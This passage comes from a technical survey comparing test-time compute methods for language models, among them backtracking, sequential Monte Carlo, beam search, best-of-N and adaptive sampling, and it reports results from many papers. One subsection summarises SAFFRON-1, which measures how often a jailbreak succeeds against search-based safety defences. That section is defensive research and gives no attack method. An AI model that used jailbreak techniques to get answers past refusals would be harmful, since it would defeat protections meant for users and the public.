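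Let T be the number of steps in a response. If every partial score is within a constant factor of the true value, the walk takes on the order of T² moves to settle. It may then be at a complete response only about one time in T, so a system may have to run it about T times, for a total of around T³ moves. A modified walk that stays longer at complete responses reduces this total to about T². Ignoring constant factors, T² is 900 moves for a response of 30 paragraphs and a million for one of 1,000 tokens. If the scores are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on the number of moves grows with T⁵.

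### Backtracking on brackets and Python tests

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on strings of correctly nested brackets. They trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, mostly square ones, and asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. They compared VGB with best-of-N and rejection sampling applied to blocks of text, using many block sizes and numbers of candidates. With a similar number of calls to the language model, no setting of either method was better than VGB in both accuracy and the number of different correct completions.

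They also had Qwen2.5-0.5B write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. They kept 1,000 correct test cases from VGB and 1,000 from the forward-only rule, and compared each set with the target distribution. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for the forward-only rule, a difference of about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects they tested and in the share of distinct test cases, 37% for both. The experiment shows that VGB's output was modestly more representative, but it doesn't compare accuracy because the researchers counted only correct test cases.

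In a third test, the model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter e. The score depended only on whether an e had already appeared and how many tokens remained. A forward-only method can avoid the letter at every token and still end up with no natural way to continue. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent across a wide range of settings. In all these experiments, VGB stopped at the first complete response it reached, which saves time but can bias the output.

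*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* tests a simpler form of backtracking. When a verifier rejects the text so far, the system erases a fixed number of tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable ones, and continues. The researchers first tested how far back to go, without a learned verifier. They collected partial bracket strings after which their model had written a wrong bracket, and made it go back from those points. Without going back, the model completed 33.1% of these strings correctly. Going back one token raised this to 36.6%, two to 43.8%, four to 59.1% and eight to 79.0%.

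Erasing further back helps, which suggests that the problem often starts well before the visible error. The researchers found that the model makes mistakes after text that is unusual for it. Erasing more tokens removes more of that text, while resampling only the wrong bracket would leave it in place.

A small trained verifier also worked well. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, the model completed 92.1% of the same strings. But the model had already failed on these strings, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On 10,000 new strings with unusual beginnings, backtracking reduced the number of errors from 240 to 179.

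The researchers then had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write Python test cases. With backtracking, 71.4% of the test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% without it. When the verifier gave random scores, the share was 66.3%, so the improvement seems to come from the verifier rather than the rewriting. However, the standard error of the baseline was 4.2 points, so the evidence is weak.

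### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

VGB makes its moves one after another, which is slow. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), described earlier as a way of sampling from the power distribution, instead corrects errors by keeping many partial responses at once. The basic version works as follows:

1. Start with N empty responses.
2. Have the base model extend each one by a step, such as a sentence.
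3. Give each partial response a weight equal to its new score divided by its score before the step.
4. Draw N partial responses from this population with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This is called resampling, and it copies some partial responses and drops others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then return one at random.

Suppose four partial responses each scored 0.4 before the latest step and now score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Their weights are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so on average resampling keeps two copies of the first, one of each of the middle two, and none of the last. The base model then continues the two copies independently, so they can diverge.

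Dividing by the previous score avoids counting it twice, since the population already reflects it, and also corrects earlier errors. If the scorer underrates a partial response at one step and rates it correctly at the next, the first weight is too small and the second is larger by the same factor. Multiplying all the weights along a response cancels every intermediate score and leaves only the final one.

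This correction works only if a copy of the partial response remains when the correction comes. Suppose only one of 16 partial responses is good, and the scorer wrongly gives it a tenth of the weight of each of the others. Resampling then drops it 90% of the time, and a correct score at the next step comes too late. Even with the same weight as the others, it would be dropped 36% of the time. A larger population makes such losses less likely.

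### How consistent the scores must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse how large the population must be. They measure the scorer's quality by its Bellman error, which is a mismatch between scores at neighbouring steps. An exact value function always equals the average of its values one step later, when the base model writes that step. An approximate one has a Bellman error of at most ε if, for every partial response:

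1/(1 + ε) ≤ V̂(text so far) / (average of V̂ after one more step) ≤ 1 + ε

For example, if a partial solution scores 0.50 and its continuations average 0.55, the two differ by a factor of 1.1, so ε is at least 0.1.

These mismatches can compound. If the final scores are exact, a score T steps before the end can be wrong by a factor of up to (1 + ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, that is about 14,000. If ε is only 1/T, the factor stays below e, or about 2.72, however long the response is. This is why an error of order 1/T is the important threshold. The number of partial responses that Zhu and Lu's guarantee requires is:

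N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

L is the largest factor by which a score can rise or fall in one step, and δ is the total variation distance the developer will accept. When ε is of order 1/T, the exponential factor is at most a constant. N then grows in proportion to T, and the total computation grows in proportion to T², which is polynomial in the length instead of exponential.

Zhu and Lu also prove lower bounds on the computation that any method needs, not only SMC. If the scores satisfy only the limit L on their changes, and so may give no useful guidance, the worst-case computation grows at least as fast as L^(2T/3). With a Bellman error of up to ε, it grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 60 steps, the first expression is about a trillion when L = 2. The second is about 11 million for ε = 0.5, 45 for ε = 0.1, and 2 for ε = 1/60. Poor guidance can therefore leave the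 computation exponential in the number of steps, though a moderate error may be manageable when a response has few steps.

The need for such a small Bellman error is compatible with VGB's guarantee, which allows every score to be wrong by a constant factor. The guarantee limits the total error of each score, while Bellman error measures how much that error changes from one step to the next. Scores that alternate between too high and too low can have a large Bellman error while staying close to the true values. Zhu and Lu's lower bound also covers scorers whose errors are all in the same direction and compound.

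Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a guarantee for SMC that depends on the scorer's average error instead of its worst one. The total variation distance from the target is at most:

√(T² · C_act · (D + 1) / N)

C_act is the step-level coverage measure from the discussion of search. D is the largest chi-squared divergence at any step between the distribution of partial responses under exact scores and the distribution under the approximate scores. SMC can process the whole population in parallel, so a response takes about T rounds, whereas VGB needs about T² sequential moves.

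For 20 steps, a C_act of 2, perfect scores and a distance of 0.1, the formula in these guarantees requires 80,000 partial responses, while experiments typically use 16 or 32. Loose bounds may explain some of the gap, but SMC itself also has a weakness. Golowich and colleagues show that even with a perfect scorer, SMC can need a population that grows with √T, although the forward-only rule would then be exact with a single response. In SMC, whether a partial response survives depends partly on which others are in the population. The researchers remove this problem with a variant that accepts or rejects each new step separately.

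*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that when partial scores are correct only to within a constant factor, any method that samples accurately must look up almost T² scores in the worst case. This settles a question that Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair posed in 2010. With exact scores, T lookups are enough for strings of 0s and 1s, so approximate scores multiply the work by nearly T. SMC spreads this work over parallel processors but doesn't reduce it. The bound doesn't apply if the target belongs to a sufficiently small known class of distributions, because a method can then learn about the target as it goes. The paper treats this learning as a model of updating a language model's weights while it works on a single problem.

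### Search that falls behind repeated sampling

Beam search has no correction like those in VGB and SMC, so it can't recover a partial response once it drops it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. One kind of scorer was a value model that predicts success, and the other was a process reward model that judges whether each step is correct.

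The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling in pass@N, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath, by the difficulty of the MATH problems. Sample size, N, is the number of complete solutions. At each step, the search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it would keep.

| Scorer | Sample size | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
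| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at a sample size of only four. At a sample size of 32, search tends to be further behind on harder problems, where it should help most. The gap was larger still when the value model had not seen problems of the same difficulty in training. With a value model trained only on Levels 1 to 4, search was 32.8 points behind on Level 5.

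To find the cause, Yu and colleagues looked at the problems that search with the value model failed to solve. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had valid partial solutions at some step but kept none of them. In the rest, the language model produced no valid partial solutions at some step. Repeated sampling can't fail by discarding a valid partial solution, because it completes every response.

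Relying less on the scores helped. When Yu and colleagues chose partial solutions at random, favoring those with high scores, the share of steps at which a valid one survived rose by up to 6.1 points on MATH and 11.8 points on problems unlike the training data. SMC makes the same kind of random choice when it resamples. Yu and colleagues measured the effect only on individual selection steps, so it is unclear how many more problems the full search would have solved.

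Pass@32 assumes a perfect selector, so repeated sampling's lead could shrink with a real one. Equal sample sizes, however, favour search, because it generates about eight times as much text for each completed solution. Search leads at a sample size of one, but comparing it with best-of-8 would be more informative.

Golowich and colleagues measured the accuracy of the returned answer and found a more favourable result for search. They compared SMC, using 32 partial responses, with best-of-32 by running each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem, with a small Qwen2.5 model and a newer process reward model. Both methods returned the complete response with the highest score. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and the results on AIME were similar. The studies differ in their metric, scorer and method of selection, so we can't tell which difference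 explains the outcomes.

Surprisingly, scores that fitted the theory better did not give better answers. On ten of the problems, Golowich and colleagues exaggerated the differences between the scores to varying degrees. Settings that took the population further from the correct distribution often produced more correct answers. They suspect that exaggerated scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. A user who needs only one correct answer can tolerate that loss, so sampling accurately from π and solving a problem are partly separate goals.

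### Looking ahead and revising

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds two corrections to SMC. The method grows 16 partial responses in blocks of 64 tokens for code or 512 for mathematics, and resamples only when a few responses hold most of the weight. It then proposes a new final block for each low-reward response that resampling has duplicated. The language model writes two continuations of each version, old and new, and the method uses them to estimate how well each version is likely to turn out. It then accepts or rejects the change with a Metropolis-Hastings rule, as in MCMC.

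The look ahead addresses late scores, because a continuation can reveal a mistake that isn't yet visible in the block. The revisions restore some of the variety that resampling removes. The table shows the accuracy of the returned response in percent. The GRPO rows are for versions of the models trained on mathematics.

| Base model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-N | 65.0 | 60.9 |
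| | SMC | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| | SMC with both corrections | 79.0 | 87.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best-of-N | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| | SMC | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| | SMC with both corrections | 78.2 | 85.4 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Best-of-N | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| | SMC | 51.6 | 62.8 |
| | SMC with both corrections | 60.4 | 78.1 |
| | GRPO | 49.2 | 52.4 |

SMC beats best-of-N by 10 to 18 points on MATH500 and 27 to 35 on HumanEval, but the comparison is unfair. Best-of-N returned the response with the highest probability under the language model, while SMC used a process reward model for mathematics and unit tests for code. Unit tests also determine whether a HumanEval answer counts as correct. If best-of-N could run the tests used for grading, it would return a correct program whenever it sampled one. The gains in the table therefore reflect the reward signal as well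 as the search.

The comparison with plain SMC is more informative, because both versions use the same rewards and the same number of partial responses. The corrections added 2.6 to 8.8 points on MATH500 and 9.1 to 15.3 on HumanEval, but they required generating extra text for the continuations and revisions. On 82 of the HumanEval problems, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues increased the number of partial responses to 128. Plain SMC levelled off at 73%, while the corrected version reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem.

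### Where sampling and search meet

SMC can behave like either sampling or search, depending on how often it resamples. If it resamples only once the responses are complete, the intermediate scores cancel and it chooses among N independent responses in proportion to their final scores, which is soft best-of-n. Each earlier round of resampling moves computation from low-scoring partial responses to high-scoring ones, as search does. If the system always kept the highest-scoring partial responses instead of drawing them at random, it would be beam search. A developer who distrusts the partial scores can therefore resample less often instead of ignoring them entirely.

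Zhu and Lu combine the two in another way. Their method builds a complete response step by step, drawing several candidates for each step and choosing among them in proportion to their scores. It then uses a Metropolis-Hastings rule to decide whether this response should replace the current one. QAlign uses the same kind of rule, but its proposals come from the base model without guidance. Search improves the proposals in Zhu and Lu's method but introduces bias, which the acceptance rule corrects. Under their guarantee for SMC, getting ten times closer to the target takes ten times as many partial responses, whereas the Metropolis-Hastings chain needs only a fixed number of additional proposals.

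VGB belongs to the same family, since Golowich and colleagues show that a run of VGB corresponds to a run of a certain SMC-like method. With enough computation, all of these methods can correct errors in the scores of partial responses, but they can't correct a reward model that overrates complete responses, because the reward model helps define the target they converge to.

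## What comparisons at equal cost show

Whether search looks better or worse than best-of-N can depend on whether the comparison is by samples, tokens or waiting time. The number of samples is a poor measure of the computation or time a method needs. With the same number of samples, Yu and colleagues' beam search generated far more text than repeated sampling, while QAlign's chain uses fewer tokens than independent draws but makes the user wait much longer.

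### Counting tokens, scorer calls and waiting time

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives simple cost formulas that count each generated token and each call to the scorer as one unit. For outputs of T tokens:

best-of-N: N·T + N

beam search: k·T + k·M·T/s

The search keeps k partial outputs, tries M candidates for each, and scores them every s tokens. With T = 256, best-of-16 uses 4,112 units, only 16 of them for scoring. A beam search with k = 4 and M = 4 that scores after every token uses 5,120 units, 4,096 of them for scoring. Scoring only every 32 tokens reduces the total to 1,152.

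The beam search formula leaves out the compute used to generate discarded candidates, which is reasonable if they differ by a single token. If each candidate is a whole sentence, the search generates k·M·T tokens, as many as best-of-16 in this example.

Scorer calls also differ in how much computation they take, which grows roughly with the scorer's size and the number of tokens it has to process. A scorer with an eighth of the language model's parameters can check eight possible next tokens with about as much computation as the model uses to generate one, provided that the scorer has stored its intermediate results for the earlier text in a key-value cache. Without the cache, it must reprocess the whole text on every call. Responses that begin the same way can also share a cache, so four 200-token responses with the same first 150 tokens need storage for 350 tokens instead of 800. Sharing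 helps search more than best-of-N, whose responses usually have little in common beyond the prompt.

For long responses, scoring can take a very small part of the computation in best-of-N. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports that, with a scorer that outputs a number directly, scoring 32 long solutions took only 2.0% of the computation used to generate them. Scoring takes a much larger share when the scorer writes out its reasoning, as in the self-verification described earlier.

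Computation also differs from waiting time. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, distinguish total tokens from sequential tokens, which a system has to generate one after another. If 16 independent responses average 1,000 tokens and the longest has 1,400, the total is 16,000 but the sequential count is 1,400. With enough parallel hardware, the minimum wait is the time needed to generate those 1,400 tokens. Beam search may have a similar sequential count, but it also has to stop and score its candidates at every step.

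A fair comparison therefore fixes one measure, such as operations, waiting time or money, and includes everything that each method spends on it.

### Difficulty and budget

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made an influential early comparison at equal budgets, using 500 MATH problems and a version of Google's PaLM 2. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. For each level and budget, they chose the best method on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

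On easy problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right, asking the model to revise its answer repeatedly could work better than drawing independent responses. Harder problems may require trying several different approaches, which favours independent responses or search with a process reward model. On the hardest problems, extra test-time computation helped very little.

When the options involved revisions, choosing the method by difficulty outperformed best-of-N while using about a quarter of the computation. When the options were ways of searching with the process reward model, the advantage was clearest at small budgets, and the reduction in computation was close to fourfold only at some points.

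These savings leave out the computation used to measure difficulty. Drawing 2,048 responses takes 32 times as much generation as best-of-64, so a developer would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less computation. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a system could reuse some of the computation from the estimate when it solves the problem.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method depends on the policy and the process reward model as well as on difficulty. With a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH500. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B guided by a process reward model roughly matched Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. Both results show that test-time computation can make up for a smaller model, but they don't show that search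 is better than best-of-N.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compares sampling and search on MATH with a budget of 64 scorer calls. Best-of-64 solved 42.4% of the problems, majority vote 44.6%, and beam search with four partial solutions 51.8%. If beam search made only 64 calls, each on a single step, it generated much less text than best-of-64, and its advantage at equal computation could be larger. But the paper also lists 64 scorer calls for majority vote, which needs none, so the counts may not be exact.

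Agarwal and colleagues tested beam search on AIME and GPQA with eight open models of up to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam widened. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, it dropped sharply once the beam held more than two partial responses. However, their beam search kept the text to which the model assigned the highest probability and used no reward model, so the result is weak evidence about reward-guided search.

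Probability can still be a useful guide in theory. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that one form of beam search has an advantage over best-of-N. This search estimates token probabilities from sampled continuations and uses a reward model only on complete responses.

### When scoring costs more than it saves

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, compared the methods as defences against a jailbreak, a technique for making a model answer requests it should refuse. Llama 3 8B generated the responses, and a small safety model, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored them. With a budget of about 90 TFLOP (90 trillion arithmetic operations), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

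The main cause was the number of scorer calls. Best-of-N makes one call per response, while the search methods make one for every candidate at every step. Increasing the candidates per partial response in beam search from two to four reduced the attack's success rate from 78.1% to 56.2%, but increased computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. The paper also points out that these responses have no short final answer, so search can't be combined with a majority vote as it often is in mathematics.

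Their remedy is a scorer with one output for every token in the vocabulary, so a single call estimates the safety score the text would have after each possible next token. They trained it on 4 million scores that Llama Guard had given to partial texts from a public dataset of conversations. At each position, the scorer learned only from the token that actually came next. Its predictions for tokens that never appeared in the training data are therefore unreliable, and the search excludes those tokens.

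With this scorer, beam search beat best-of-N. The table shows the attack's success rate on two sets of harmful prompts, with the same amount of computation for every defence.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search, ordinary scorer | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Beam search, new scorer | 17.5% | 40.9% |

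In a separate test of how results changed with computation, the new method needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce the success rate to around 40%, while the strongest alternative needed about 190 TFLOP. The new method shares caches between responses, but it still outperformed best-of-N when best-of-N shared them too.

The responses in these experiments had at most 32 tokens, so a response that counted as safe could still have turned harmful if it had continued. Longer responses would also change how much compute generating takes relative to scoring. The experiments covered only one policy and one jailbreak. The scorer works only with language models that divide text into the same tokens as it does.

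The comparison at 90 TFLOP also used a small sample. The reported success rates for different amounts of search are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used about 32 prompts. A single prompt would then change a rate by about 3 percentage points. The TFLOP figures measure operations, not waiting time.

### When the prompt explains the gain

Even equal token budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for planning disaster-response workflows, in which a model must choose among 26 tools and connect their inputs and outputs. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on 183 tasks. "Found" is the number of tasks with a correct workflow among the candidates, and "returned" is the number for which a vote selected a correct workflow.

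| Method | Found | Returned | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 139 | 121 | 238,000 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 | 242,000 |
| Independent sampling with the tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 | 242,000 |

The tree search's apparent advantage in finding correct workflows disappeared when independent sampling used the same prompt. In this configuration, the search generated complete workflows one after another without using the earlier ones, so it was effectively independent sampling.

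Chen and colleagues also tried a search that could build on earlier results by rephrasing the task, dividing it up or refining a solution. With Qwen3.5-9B, this search found correct workflows for 147 tasks in each of two runs, compared with 159 and 162 for independent sampling. A wider version of the search used 54% more tokens and found correct workflows for only three more tasks.

A smaller trial on 40 tasks tested whether rewards helped this search choose which branch to extend. Reward-guided search found a correct workflow for 35 tasks and returned a correct one for 31. Search that chose branches at random found one for 37 and returned one for 29, while independent sampling found one for 35 and returned one for 32. All three methods used about a million tokens per task, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

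The rewards did influence the search, but they often led it back to finished workflows that already had high scores. As a result, 210 of its 640 rounds explored nothing new, compared with 156 when it chose branches at random. The researchers warn against generalizing from 40 tasks on which success rates were already high. Independent sampling found a correct workflow for all but five of them, so search had little room to do better.

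Their audit also shows how easily a comparison can understate token use. One set of candidates combined the results of two runs. It seemed to use 232,000 tokens per task when they counted only the candidates they kept, but the two runs had generated 414,000 tokens per task in total.

### When more checking stops helping

A system can also spend its budget on checking candidates more often. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, show why this eventually stops helping when a model judges its own solutions. Suppose p is the probability that the model scores a particular wrong solution at least as high as a particular correct one. They split this probability into two parts:

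p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, which reflects consistent errors, and the second is the variance, which reflects inconsistent judgements. If the model prefers the wrong solution 60% of the time, the two parts are 0.36 and 0.24. Averaging many scores makes the ranking more consistent, but if the wrong solution has the higher average score, p approaches 1 and the mistake becomes nearly certain.

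Buvanesh and colleagues reduced the errors by scoring random groups of four solutions together instead of one at a time. With 128 solutions per problem, this improved the best accuracy by up to 7 points over earlier methods, but accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. They estimate that bias would account for 91–99% of the remaining ranking errors as computation increased.

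The same pattern appeared with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it judged its own attempts at command-line tasks, accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. In a preliminary test, using different models as judges reduced the bias in a small Qwen model's rankings.

They also used group scoring in a search that started with up to 128 solutions and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter every 2,048 tokens. On programming problems, its best accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B was 10 points above the best result from two other ways of scoring partial solutions, over a similar range of compute. On AIME, group scoring did about as well as the model's own confidence, which takes less compute. The main experiment compared these search methods only with one another, so it doesn't show that search is better than best-of-N for the same compute.

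### Stopping weak responses early

Stopping unpromising responses before they finish can also make best-of-N cheaper. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, use the fact that short texts take up little memory. A graphics processor can hold thousands of beginnings, but far fewer complete responses. Their method therefore works as follows:

1. Start as many responses as the processor can hold, perhaps 5,000.
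2. When memory is nearly full, score all the unfinished responses with an ordinary reward model.
3. Stop a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as memory fills up, then return the finished response with the highest score.

If the system stops half of the responses in each round, 125 of 4,000 remain after five rounds. With Llama-3-8B, the method running on one processor reached a reward that best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 processors to reach in a similar waiting time. The saving in computation may partly reflect the software, because Sun and colleagues ran best-of-N with a standard library and the new method with their own optimised system.

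GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new method's responses to those of best-of-120 in 66.2% of comparisons, averaged over three language models. It preferred best-of-3,840's responses to those of best-of-120 in 62.9%. With Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3,840 had the higher rate, at 76.1% compared with 69.4% for the new method.

Early stopping relies on scores of partial responses, so it isn't a pure form of best-of-N. Like beam search, it can discard the best response if that response starts badly. Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation between partial and final scores, but TreeBoN reports little correlation in tests of longer responses.

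Speculative rejection always returns one of the original independent draws, because it doesn't create new branches from the remaining responses as beam search does. The built-in limit on harm therefore still applies. But the N in that limit is the number of responses started, and with 5,000 of them the limit offers little protection.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a simpler method that needs no partial scores. It starts N responses in parallel, stops when the first k have finished, and takes a majority vote among those k. This saves computation and waiting time, but it works only if shorter responses are at least as accurate as longer ones. On harder problems, DeepSeek-R1's shorter responses were correct 61% of the time and its longer ones 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%, so the method would favour the less accurate responses.

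### Drafting with a smaller model

Guided speculative inference, mentioned earlier, saves time by having a small model write most of the response. At each reasoning step, the small model proposes n candidates, and a process reward model scores them. Geuter and colleagues then adjust each score for how likely the larger model would have been to write the same step:

adjusted reward = r + 0.05 · log(p_large(step) / p_small(step))

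The factor 0.05 is β as defined earlier; Geuter and colleagues use the symbol for its inverse, 20, and so divide by it.

The system picks a candidate step at random, favouring those with high adjusted rewards, and keeps it if its adjusted reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model writes n candidates of its own, and the system picks one of them at random, favouring those with high ordinary rewards.

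With 1.7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and n = 16, the system accepted 91.5% of the steps chosen from the small model. The average time per problem fell from about 45 seconds with the large model alone to about 33 seconds, while accuracy fell by 3% in relative terms. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model took a significant part of the remaining time, so a smaller one could save more time.

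Both methods in this comparison choose among candidates after every step. The experiment therefore shows how to make search over partial responses faster, but not how much computation it takes compared with best-of-N on whole responses.

### Adapting N to the waiting time

In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) sample whole responses and vary the number drawn. Their system generates a first batch, measures how long that takes, and decides whether to draw a second. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy and a second would be slow too.

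Let u be the share of the language model's responses that score below the best one so far. Drawing N more responses raises this share by an average of:

N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)

If the best response so far beats 95% of ordinary ones, 20 more draws raise that percentage by an average of 1.9 points. Suppose the developer counts each second of waiting as a loss of 0.2 points and ignores the cost of generation. The system then draws a second batch if it expects to wait 5 seconds, a loss of 1 point, but not if it expects to wait 20 seconds, a loss of 4 points.

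Jacobson and colleagues tested this on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt dataset, in simulations that combined stored rewards with artificial delays. The table shows the saving in cost compared with best-of-40 at the same reward. Cost is the number of responses plus the waiting time, with each second counted as 10 or 100 responses.

| Effect of batch size on waiting time | One second = 10 responses | One second = 100 responses |
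|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partial | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fully proportional | 14.0% | 28.2% |

If the server can generate a large batch as quickly as a small one, drawing all the responses at once is close to the best strategy. Adapting N is most useful when larger batches take longer. When waiting time is ignored and only the number of responses counts, adapting N saves 10.1%.

These simulations assumed that delays vary widely and that the first batch's delay predicts the second's as well as possible. Measuring the delay helps less when delays vary less or the prediction is less accurate. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a live server.
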